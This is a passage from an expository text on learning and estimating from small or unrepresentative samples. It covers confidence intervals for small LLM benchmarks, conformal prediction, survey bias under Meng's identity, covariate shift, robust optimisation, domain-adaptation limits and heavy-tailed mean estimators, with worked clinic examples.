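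Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, made a similar comparison for models that classify the outputs of other models as safe or unsafe. To adapt such a judge to a new task, they used a change as small as 80 bits before compression. On their smallest data set, with 792 examples, one judge had a measured error of 20% and a PAC-Bayes bound of 39%. The PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter than held-out bounds when the test set was tiny, but not once it contained about 10% of the examples, or roughly 80 cases. Lamb and colleagues also defend PAC-Bayes on the ground that a held-out bound depends only on the number of mistakes and the number of cases, so it doesn't help explain why one model generalises better than another.

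### Error bars that vanish

People who evaluate language models face the clinic's problem when they score a finished model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Specialised benchmarks are often small because good questions are expensive. CUAD, a collection of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. The usual error bar comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes the average of many independent results. If a model answers a fraction a of N questions correctly, the 95% interval is

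a ± 1.96·√(a(1 − a)/N).

The central limit theorem describes what happens as a sample grows without limit, so intervals based on it can fail visibly on small samples. A model that answers 27 of 30 questions correctly gets a 95% interval from 79.3% to 100.7%. A model that answers all 30 correctly gets an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults on real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions.

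To measure how often the intervals miss, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the results, also fell short of 95%.

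The interval fails much more often for very good models than the average over all accuracies suggests. A model with a true accuracy of 95% answers all 30 questions correctly 21% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true accuracy. Coverage for this model is only about 78%. For a model with a true accuracy of 99%, even 100 questions are too few, because it gets a perfect score 37% of the time.

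Better intervals are no harder to compute. The CLT interval estimates the spread from the observed score, so a perfect score appears to have no spread. The Wilson interval, from 1927, includes every true accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96·√(θ(1 − θ)/N) of θ. A Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the distribution that results from treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updating on the results. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the two-sided version of the exact binomial bound.

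| 95% interval | 27 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Both had close to the right coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. But Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the four that guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, which may matter more for a safety claim than a slightly narrower interval.

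The main simulation also favours the Bayesian method, because its true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with models that were mostly good or mostly bad. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the CLT ones, and often did better.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the CLT works well when N is large enough, but point out that it is hard to tell in advance how large N must be. They deliberately name no threshold, and there is little need for one because the alternatives perform just as well on large benchmarks.

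### A hundred questions from ten templates

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get all of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this case, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

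Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects the error in scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and fills it with different names and numbers. A small language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on 10 variants from each of 10 templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates the nominal 95% intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time.

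A formula from survey sampling accounts for most of this. If each source supplies V problems, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. Here ρ was about 0.74, so the factor for V = 10 is 2.8, and the 100 problems are worth about 13 unrelated ones. Adding more variants hardly helps. With 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

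The evaluated problems give a poor estimate of ρ when they come from few sources. Qiu estimated it from a separate pilot of 15 original questions and widened the intervals accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. The correction failed for a different score, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of only 76% for 10 templates.

Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, ρ was typically about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from 2 repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

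### Conformal prediction, step by step

An error bar on the overall accuracy leaves open how far to trust the prediction for one patient. Conformal prediction attaches a set of plausible answers to each prediction and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. Suppose the clinic wants to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which works as follows:

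1. Train any model on one part of the data.
2. Take n other patients, the calibration set, and compute a score for each that is large when the model is badly wrong. Here the score is the difference in days between the prediction and the actual stay.
3. Sort the scores and pick the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the error rate that the clinic will accept.
4. For a new patient, include every length of stay whose score would be no larger than this threshold. If the threshold is 4 days and the model predicts 10, the set runs from 6 to 14 days.

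The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the calibration patients and the new patient come from the same source, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Leaving ties aside, the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n + 1), and k is chosen to make this at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds for any distribution and any model, however poor.

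With 19 calibration patients and α = 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores and the coverage is exactly 19/20 = 95%. With 18 patients, k would still be 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the set would have to include every possible length of stay to keep the guarantee. A 95% set therefore needs at least 19 calibration patients to exclude any length of stay.

### What "valid at every n" means

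The 95% is an average over new patients and over all the calibration sets the clinic could have drawn. Once the clinic has its 19 patients, the threshold is fixed, and the true coverage may be above or below 95%. It is below 90% if all 19 patients have scores in the lowest 90% of the population, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%. In general, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. With 99 calibration patients the mean is still 95%, but the chance of coverage below 90% drops to 2.5%.

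This lends some support to Sapir's complaint that guarantees describe samples the clinic did not draw. But *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) showed that the split method also supports statements about the calibration set in hand, at a chosen confidence. These statements separate the chance of an unlucky calibration set from the ordinary error rate. If the clinic uses the largest of 30 scores as its threshold, it can be 95% confident that at most 9.5% of future patients fall outside their sets. The same calculation gives the 9.5% figure for 30 tests without a mistake. For 95% confidence in 95% coverage, the clinic needs 59 calibration patients instead of 19.

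"Valid at every n" therefore means that average coverage is at least 95% for any calibration size fixed in advance, not just in the limit of large n. Checking again after each new patient requires a stronger guarantee. Having few patients affects the width of the sets. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction would cover 95% of patients. With 19 calibration patients, the median half-width is only slightly larger, at 2.1 standard deviations, but it varies between clinics. One clinic in ten would get a half-width below 1.6, and another one in ten would get one above 2.8.

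Patients used for calibration cannot also be used to train the model. If the clinic calibrates on 19 of its 30 patients, it has only 11 left for training, so the model will make larger errors and produce wider sets. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this trade-off between the length of the intervals and the error in their coverage. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate answer, which is often too slow. According to *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), it also cannot guarantee coverage for the particular sample in hand.

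A poor model or score makes the sets useless but not invalid. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are pure noise, where each set is a random selection of answers just large enough to contain the right one at the required rate. Sometimes the sets are uninformative even with the best model. If every patient has an 80% chance of being ill whatever the measurements, a set with one diagnosis is right at most 80% of the time. To reach 95% coverage, the clinic has to answer "ill or healthy" for at least three-quarters of its patients, however many records it has.

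Average coverage of 95% across patients also doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for each kind of patient. If coverage is 98% for the 90% of patients with a common condition and 68% for the rest, the average is still 95%. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every combination of measurements unless its prediction sets are uninformative.

The minimum of 19 applies to methods that use ranks alone. *Inductive randomness predictors* (Vovk, 2025) shows that 7 calibration patients can be enough if the clinic fixes the interval's width beforehand, say 5 days either side of the prediction. If all 7 patients' stays fall inside their intervals, the clinic uses the same width for the next patient. Otherwise, it allows every length of stay. If a fraction p of patients fall outside, the method fails only when the first 7 are inside and the next is outside, which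 has probability p(1 − p)⁷, at most 4.9% for any p. But the 95% coverage counts the method as correct whenever it rules nothing out. Even after all 7 patients fall inside, the exact binomial upper limit on p is 35%.

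## What makes a sample unrepresentative

The guarantees so far require the clinic's records and its future patients to come from the same source. Records can misrepresent those patients through bad luck or biased selection, and more data will correct only the bad luck.

### Bad luck and biased selection

Suppose 5% of patients have diabetes. A random sample of 30 patients includes no one with diabetes 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and 6% of the time it includes four or more, which is at least 13% of the sample. With 100 patients, the chance of including no one with diabetes falls to 0.6%. Still, a small sample is nearly always unrepresentative in some respect. If ten unrelated traits each occur in 5% of patients, a sample of 30 lacks at least one of them 91% of the time.

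Now suppose people with diabetes are half as likely as others to come to this clinic, because many see a specialist instead. As records accumulate, their share of the records settles at 2.6%. If they never come, their share is zero at every sample size.

Despite Sapir's complaint that learning theory has no room for unrepresentative samples, it defines a representative one at a fixed n. A sample is ε-representative for a hypothesis class if

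|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≤ ε for every predictor f in the class.

Sterkenburg calls this property "what you see is what you get", and uniform convergence means that large enough i.i.d. samples probably have it.

Under this definition, the same 30 records can be representative for one class of predictors and not for another. Suppose they include nobody with diabetes but exactly match the other 95% of patients. A rule's empirical risk is then its error rate a among those patients, while its true risk is 0.95a + 0.05b, where b is its error rate among people with diabetes. The two risks differ by at most 5 percentage points, and are equal if the rule does equally well on both groups. But the sample is unrepresentative for the class of all predictors, because that class includes rules that memorise the 30 records and do badly on everyone else.

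The definition concerns overall error only. A sample can be 5%-representative while hiding a rule that is wrong about every person with diabetes.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for the damage that selection does to an average. Suppose a town has N people, and the clinic has records of n of them. Let G be 1 for a person who is ill and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 for a person in the records and 0 otherwise. Now pick one of the N people at random. The proportion of ill people in the records is E(RG)/E(R), and the proportion in the town is E(G). The difference is

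(E(RG) − E(R)·E(G)) / E(R) = Cov(R, G) / E(R).

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Since E(R) = n/N and the standard deviation of R is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)), the difference becomes

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being in the records and being ill, and σ is the standard deviation of G in the town. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is pure algebra and assumes nothing about how people came to be in the records, though it does assume that the records are correct.

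In a town of 1,000 people, half of them ill, suppose a clinic's records cover 12% of the ill and 8% of the healthy. Then 60 of its 100 records are from ill people, an error of 10 points. This error is the product of a correlation of only 0.067, a quantity factor of 3 and a σ of 0.5. A random sample of 25 people would typically be off by about as much, so the effective sample size is 25. If the clinic doubles its coverage to 24% of the ill and 16% of the healthy, 120 of its 200 records are from ill people, so the error is still 10 points and the effective sample size is still 25.

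Random sampling works because it makes the correlation tiny. The average of ρ² over all possible random samples is 1/(N − 1), which cancels the N in the quantity factor. This is why 1,000 randomly chosen people can describe a country as accurately as 1,000 can describe a city. Without random sampling, nothing forces ρ to shrink as N grows, and a correlation that looks negligible can make a very large sample inaccurate. Using survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The real margin of error is about 5 points, while the usual formula gives 0.06.

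Size does help once the records cover most of the population. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of people and gets responses from 60% of them with an administrative data set that covers 80% of the population. The quantity factor is about 26 times smaller for the administrative data set, so it gives the better estimate unless its correlation is more than 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the advantage drops to a factor of 13.

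The identity applies to learning if we let G be 1 when a fixed rule misdiagnoses the person and 0 otherwise. The sample average of G is then the rule's empirical risk, and the population average is its error rate in the whole town. A sample is therefore representative for a class of rules if, for every rule in the class, being in the records has almost no correlation with being misdiagnosed. The clinic cannot check this from its own records, because everyone in them has R = 1.

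### Quarter of a million answers, worth about ten

In spring 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had nearly complete counts to compare with the survey results. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used Meng's identity to analyse the surveys' errors.

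| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points | 141 |

The last column is calculated from the errors. The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) gives the Facebook survey's estimate as 70% and the CDC's figure as 53%. A random sample of size m has a mean squared error of 0.53 × 0.47/m, which equals the survey's squared error, 0.17², when m is 8.6. Bradley and colleagues report an effective size below 10 for April, which supports the headline figure of about 10. If the CDC's counts are off by up to 5%, the May figure could be between 6 and 13. With about 255 million adults in the country, a correlation of roughly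 0.01 is enough to produce the error.

The Facebook survey recruited active Facebook users and adjusted the results for age and gender but not for education. In late March, people with no more than a high school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 39% of adults but only 21% of the survey's weighted sample. Judging by the Household Pulse's vaccination rates for each level of education, this difference explains only about 3 points of the survey's 11-point error that week. The Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, and it still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted its March data for only age and gender, the estimate was off by just 2 points, so careful recruitment seems to have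 mattered more than the adjustments.

Bradley and colleagues write that larger samples magnify bias. Gelman (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys*, objected that a smaller Facebook survey would have been just as biased, and Kuriwaki agreed that "persist" is the right word. As a sample grows, bias makes up a larger share of the error, and the usual error bars do more harm. Suppose a survey of an evenly divided population is biased by 3 points. Its 95% interval contains the truth about 94% of the time with 30 answers, 52% with 1,000 and almost never with 10,000. A clinic with 30 patients gets some protection from its wide error bars, but they don't make its estimate more accurate. Small surveys can also be badly biased. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey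 data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points.

The researchers who run the Facebook survey dispute what its effective size means. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that it overestimated vaccination but point out that they designed it to detect trends and compare places. If every state's figure is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the states is still correct. A sample of 10 people could not rank 50 states at all, and in their simulations a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did on 27 March, close to its worst date, and more than 70,000 to match it in some earlier weeks.

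They are right about the ranking, and Bradley and colleagues' own figures show good agreement with the CDC's ranking by May. The survey was worse at tracking the national trend. Its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. An effective sample size therefore applies to only one question about a data set, just as a sample is representative only for one hypothesis class.

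### Weighting the records

If the clinic knows how its records differ from its future patients, it may be able to correct for the difference. The usual assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of measurements changes but patients with the same measurements are equally likely to be ill in both populations. If P(x) is the probability of measurements x in the source of the records and Q(x) is their probability among future patients, importance weighting counts each record w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) times. The weighted empirical risk then equals the future patients' risk on average, because P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Q(x).

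Suppose that 24 of the 30 records come from patients with a high blood marker and 6 from patients with a low one, the same proportions as in the source, but that future patients will be split evenly between the two groups. Each high-marker record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each low-marker record gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A rule that misdiagnoses 1 of the 24 and 3 of the 6 has an ordinary empirical risk of 13%. Its weighted risk is (1 × 0.625 + 3 × 2.5)/30 = 27%, which is a better estimate of its error on future patients.

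Weighting the records makes the estimate noisier, because a few of them then count for a lot. A standard formula for the effective sample size is n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

| High-marker and low-marker records | Weight of a low-marker record | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 1 | 30 |
| 24 and 6 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 29 and 1 | 15 | 4 |
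| 30 and 0 | undefined | none |

In the third row, one patient represents half of all future patients. The last row has no low-marker records to weight. If the rule errs on 5% of high-marker patients, its error on future patients could be anything from 2.5% to 52.5%. A million more high-marker records would not narrow that range. The clinic needs records from low-marker patients or an assumption about them.

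This formula accounts for the noise that weighting adds, but not for any bias that remains. For the Household Pulse, it reduces 75,000 answers to the equivalent of about 16,000, but the actual error is what we would expect from a random sample of 13. Weighting cannot remove bias if selection depends on the answer itself. If vaccinated people are more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education, weighting by those traits does not correct the difference.

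Weights can even make an estimate worse. According to Meng, when the sample is a small part of the population, weighting multiplies the error by √(1 + CV²) and also changes the correlation. For the 24 and 6 records the multiplier is 1.25, so weighting an average reduces its error only if it cuts the correlation by more than a fifth. The clinic must also estimate the weights, and if it wrongly concludes that a group is very rare in its records, that group will get a very large weight.

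### Preparing for the worst nearby population

To use importance weights, the clinic must know the mix of its future patients. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) asks only for a range. The clinic specifies a set of distributions around the one in its records, with a radius r that limits how far they may differ from it. It then chooses the predictor whose worst error over the whole set is lowest:

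minimise over f: max { R_Q(f) : distance(Q, Pₙ) ≤ r },

where Pₙ is the distribution of the training set and R_Q(f) is the error of f on patients from Q. If the future distribution is in the set, the error will be no higher than that worst case.

Rule A is the rule from the last example. Rule B misdiagnoses 4 of the 24 high-marker patients and 1 of the 6 low-marker patients. ERM selects A, which makes 4 mistakes to B's 5. But B misdiagnoses a sixth of each group, so its error is 16.7% whatever the mix, while A's error rises with the share of low-marker patients. We assume for now that these error rates are exact. If the radius allows the low-marker share to move by up to 30 points from its present 20%, A's worst-case error is 27%, so DRO selects B. The two rules have equal error at a share of 27%, so for any radius below about 7 points DRO selects A, as ERM does. If future patients resemble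 the records, choosing B adds 3.3 points of error.

A radius that guards against bad luck can shrink as records accumulate. With 6 low-marker patients out of 30, the exact 95% interval for their true share runs from 8% to 39%, and a clinic that prepares for every share in that interval chooses B. With 600 out of 3,000, the interval is 19% to 21%, and the clinic chooses A. More records don't justify shrinking a radius that guards against biased selection. The clinic cannot work out that radius from the records, for the same reason that it cannot estimate Meng's correlation from them, so it has to use outside knowledge, such as how much the mix of patients has differed between hospitals in the past. DRO also doesn't correct for having few patients in each group. Rule A's error rate on low-marker patients is estimated from 3 mistakes in 6 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere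 from 12% to 88%.

The choice of distance matters as much as the radius. Suppose the set contains every reweighting of the 30 records up to some total amount, regardless of group. The worst case for any rule puts extra weight on the records it gets wrong. A rule with fewer mistakes never has a higher worst case, so DRO can choose the same rule as ERM, with a higher estimate of its error rate. Since reweighting cannot create records, the set also excludes populations with kinds of patient that the clinic has never seen.

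Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the patients' measurements would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the clinic allows an average move of 0.1 units per patient, or 3 units in total for 30 patients. If the correctly diagnosed patients nearest to a boundary are 0.5 units away from it, 6 of them can cross in the worst case, adding 20 points to the error. If they are 1 unit away, only 3 can cross. This version of DRO therefore favours boundaries with a wide margin, as the support vector machine does. It covers new patients who resemble old ones, but covering a very different group can require a radius so large that the worst-case error becomes uninformative for almost any rule.

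### What no learner can do when the population changes

The more a new population differs from the one a rule was learned from, the larger the rule's error on it can be. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) restates a bound on this error by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. On the new population, the rule's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most the sum of three terms: one that shrinks as n grows, twice the average difference in how the two populations label the same case, and twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. If 80% of the clinic's records are high-marker but only 50% of its future patients are, and the populations are otherwise alike, that distance is 0.3. The bound then allows 60 extra percentage points of error, however many records the clinic has.

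An upper bound may be pessimistic, but some of the difficulty of learning from an unrepresentative sample is real. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that are given measurements and diagnoses for patients from the old population, but only measurements for patients from the new one. They asked which assumptions about the two populations make learning possible. Three natural candidates are covariate shift, a small distance between the two sets of measurements when judged using the hypothesis class, and a single predictor in the class that does well on both populations.

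Covariate shift and a good joint predictor do not guarantee that a learner will do well on future patients. Suppose all the records are from high-marker patients and all future patients have a low marker. The class contains two rules that are both perfect on high-marker patients but disagree about every low-marker patient. One of them is right about everyone, but the learner cannot tell which from the records. Whatever the learner does, its expected error on future patients is at least 50% for one of the two possible correct rules.

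Covariate shift and a small distance are not enough either. Suppose the old laboratory's device reports only odd numbers and the new one's only even numbers, on a very fine scale. Everyone with an odd reading is ill and everyone with an even reading is healthy. Covariate shift holds, since each reading always goes with the same diagnosis. The distance is small, since rules that cut the scale at one point can barely separate the two sets of readings. But a learner trained only on the old laboratory's patients, who are all ill, will classify everyone as ill and be wrong about every patient at the new laboratory.

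The example is contrived, but it shows that those two assumptions give no general guarantee. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the error in such cases can exceed one half with high probability, and that covariate shift, the assumption behind importance weighting, is redundant when the other two hold. The clinic can partly check the distance by comparing measurements, but it would have to diagnose some of the new patients to check whether a good joint predictor exists.

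Even where learning is possible, it may take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible cases grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the populations are related, and even if a small class contains a perfect rule for the new population. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be undiagnosed patients from the new population, and the number of diagnosed patients needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. A clinic that expects a different mix of patients could therefore gain a lot from measuring some of them before they are diagnosed.

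### A claimed guarantee for hospitals not yet seen

In domain generalisation, the learner has data from several sources, such as hospitals, and must do well at a new one from which it has nothing at all. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, answers the title's question with yes, for structural risk minimisation with a strong enough penalty on complexity. With E hospitals and N patients from each, the main bound on how far the error at new hospitals exceeds the empirical risk is

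β·√(ln(1/δ)/(2EN)) + 2√2·M·d.

Here β is an upper bound on how much a rule's empirical risk can change if one hospital's data are replaced, M is the largest possible loss, and d is the average distance between the old and new hospitals, measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The second term does not shrink with more patients, more hospitals or a stronger penalty. Zheng acknowledges that nothing can be done about it, because the learner has no data from the new hospitals. If the share of high-marker patients falls from 80% to 50%, d is 0.23 and the term alone is 64 percentage points. To keep it below 10 points, d must be below 0.035. The guarantee is therefore informative only to someone who already knows that the new hospitals closely resemble the old ones.

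The first term is wrong as stated. The proof uses a standard inequality about averages, but it multiplies the margin of error by EN and fails to multiply β by it too. Take 100 hospitals with one patient each, and a rule that is right about half the time at each hospital. Replacing one patient changes the empirical risk by at most 0.01, so β = 0.01, and the formula puts the gap between the true and empirical risk below 0.12 points with 95% confidence. But the empirical risk has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true risk exceeds it by more than 0.12 points about 46% of the time. The correct calculation gives a margin of 12 points, the same as Hoeffding's inequality. The proof also treats the rule as fixed, then applies the result to a rule learned from the data, on the ground that the fixed rule was arbitrary. The same reasoning would justify trusting the best of 1,000 worthless rules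 because the law of large numbers holds for each of them.

A sound guarantee for new hospitals is possible if we instead assume that the old and new hospitals are all random draws from one large population. Each hospital then counts as a single example, however many patients it has, so a clinic with data only from its own patients has a sample of one hospital. If a rule fixed in advance performs acceptably at all 30 of 30 randomly chosen hospitals, we can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than 9.5% of the others.

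## Outliers, heavy tails and corrupted examples

A few records that look nothing like the rest can also make a sample misleading. Sapir claims that there can be no such outliers if the training set grows without end, but this is true of only one kind of outlier.

If a sample happens to contain too many rare but genuine values, such as the stay of the 1 patient in 100 who remains in hospital for months, more data will bring their share closer to the true rate. More data will not correct for records that are wrong. Suppose everyone stays 5 days, and a clerk enters 1 stay in 20 in hours instead of days, so that 5 becomes 120. As the clerk adds more records, the average will approach 10.75 days instead of 5.

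The clinic may not be able to tell which kind of outlier it has. A recorded stay of 105 could mean 105 days, which the clinic should include in its average, or 105 hours (about four days), which it should correct or discard.

### One long stay among twenty patients

Suppose the clinic wants to know the average stay so that it can plan its beds. Of its patients, 99% stay 5.2 days on average, with little variation, and 1% stay 105 days. The true average is 6.2 days, and the standard deviation σ is about 10 days. The clinic cannot leave out the long stays, because they take up 17% of all bed-days. It has 20 records, here in five blocks of four:

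| Block | Stays in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 3, 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7, 2, 5, 8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 105, 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 3, 7, 6, 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6, 5, 8, 5 | 6 |

The sample mean is 10.2 days, four days too high, because of one patient's long stay. An estimator called median-of-means averages each block and returns the middle average, which is 5.5 days. The long stay distorts only one block's average, and the result would be the same if that stay were 1,000 days. The ordinary median of all 20 stays is 5 days, and it would remain near 5 with a million patients. Median-of-means approaches the true average as the blocks get larger, because each large block contains roughly the true proportion of long stays.

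Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, takes a different approach. The sample mean is the number y for which the differences Xᵢ − y add up to zero, where Xᵢ is the i-th value. Catoni's estimator is the y that solves

Σ ψ(α(Xᵢ − y)) = 0, with ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

For small differences, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, but for large ones it grows only logarithmically. The factor α, which depends on σ, n and the required confidence, determines which differences count as large. For σ = 10 and 95% confidence, α is 0.048. The 105-day stay then counts as about 66 days, and the estimate is 8.3 days.

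Both alternatives are closer to 6.2 days than the sample mean is, but only 18% of samples of 20 contain a long stay. In the other 82%, all three methods give about 5.2 days, and no formula can correct for the missing long stays using the sample alone.

### What each estimator guarantees

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, compare error bounds that hold for every distribution with standard deviation σ. Such a distribution may have heavy tails, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

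- σ·√(1/(nδ)) for the sample mean,
- σ·√(32·ln(1/δ)/n) for median-of-means with 8·ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up,
- σ·√(2·ln(2/δ)/(n − 2·ln(2/δ))) for Catoni's estimator, if n is larger than 2·ln(2/δ).

The first bound depends directly on the failure rate δ, while the others depend only on its logarithm. The table below gives the bounds for 1,000 values, in multiples of σ. Its last column is the sample mean's error when the data follow a bell curve.

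| Confidence | Sample mean | Median-of-means | Catoni's estimator | Sample mean, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.086 | 0.062 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.124 | 0.104 |
| 99.9999% | 31.6 | 0.66 | 0.173 | 0.155 |

At 99.9% confidence, the sample mean's bound is eight times Catoni's, and the clinic would need about 65 times as many patients to match it using the sample mean. At 95%, however, median-of-means has the worst bound of the three. Its bound is better than the sample mean's only above about 99.4% confidence.

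The proof for median-of-means has two steps. First, the average of a block of m values is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, whatever the distribution. Second, the median of k block averages can be further off than that only if at least half of the averages are too, which has probability at most e^(−k/8).

The sample mean can be off by about as much as its bound allows. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000, except that one patient in a million needs an extra $1,000,000 of care. The standard deviation σ is $1,000. A sample of 1,000 patients has a 0.1% chance of including such a patient, who would raise the sample mean by $1,000, or one σ, which matches the bound in the table. Median-of-means would put that patient in one of its 56 blocks and still return $1,000, one dollar below the true average.

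With ten million patients, the sample would contain about ten such bills, and the sample mean would typically be within 32 cents of the true mean. Catoni suggests that the weakness went unnoticed partly because it disappears when one fixes the distribution and lets the sample grow. He sees this as an example of the pitfalls of asymptotic studies. Catoni is a theorist, but he agrees with Sapir on this point, and he responded with bounds for a given n.

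A failure rate of even 0.1% matters when a clinic compares many predictors. If it compares 50 and wants 95% confidence in all the comparisons, it needs 99.9% confidence in each, by the union bound. Heavy tails matter here only if a single error can be very large, which is not the case in diagnosis, where each patient adds either 0 or 1 to the count of mistakes. If the clinic predicts lengths of stay and measures squared error, a 105-day patient with a predicted stay of 5 days adds 10,000, as much as 2,500 patients whose predictions are off by 2 days. Lugosi and Mendelson therefore also use median-of-means to choose between predictors of this kind.

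At n = 20 the advantage depends even more on the confidence level. For the clinic's stays, with σ = 10, the 90% error bound is 7.1 days for the sample mean and 6.5 for Catoni's estimator. At 99.9% confidence, the bounds are 71 and 18 days. For median-of-means with k = 5 blocks, exact binomial probabilities give 90% confidence that the error is at most 10 days, while the bound of e^(−k/8) on the failure probability gives only 46%. The theorem for median-of-means would require 56 blocks for 99.9% confidence, and there are only 20 patients.

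Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, improve the bound for small samples. Instead of choosing a function like ψ by hand, they compute the one that minimises the chance of an error larger than a chosen margin. The resulting bound holds for every n and is equivalent to

σ·√((2/δ)^(2/n) − 1).

At 99.9% confidence, this bound is 11 days for the 20 patients, while Catoni's is 18 days. For 1,000 patients, the two bounds are almost the same. Van Parys and Zwart also prove that no estimator can make the chance of such an error fall at a faster exponential rate as n grows.

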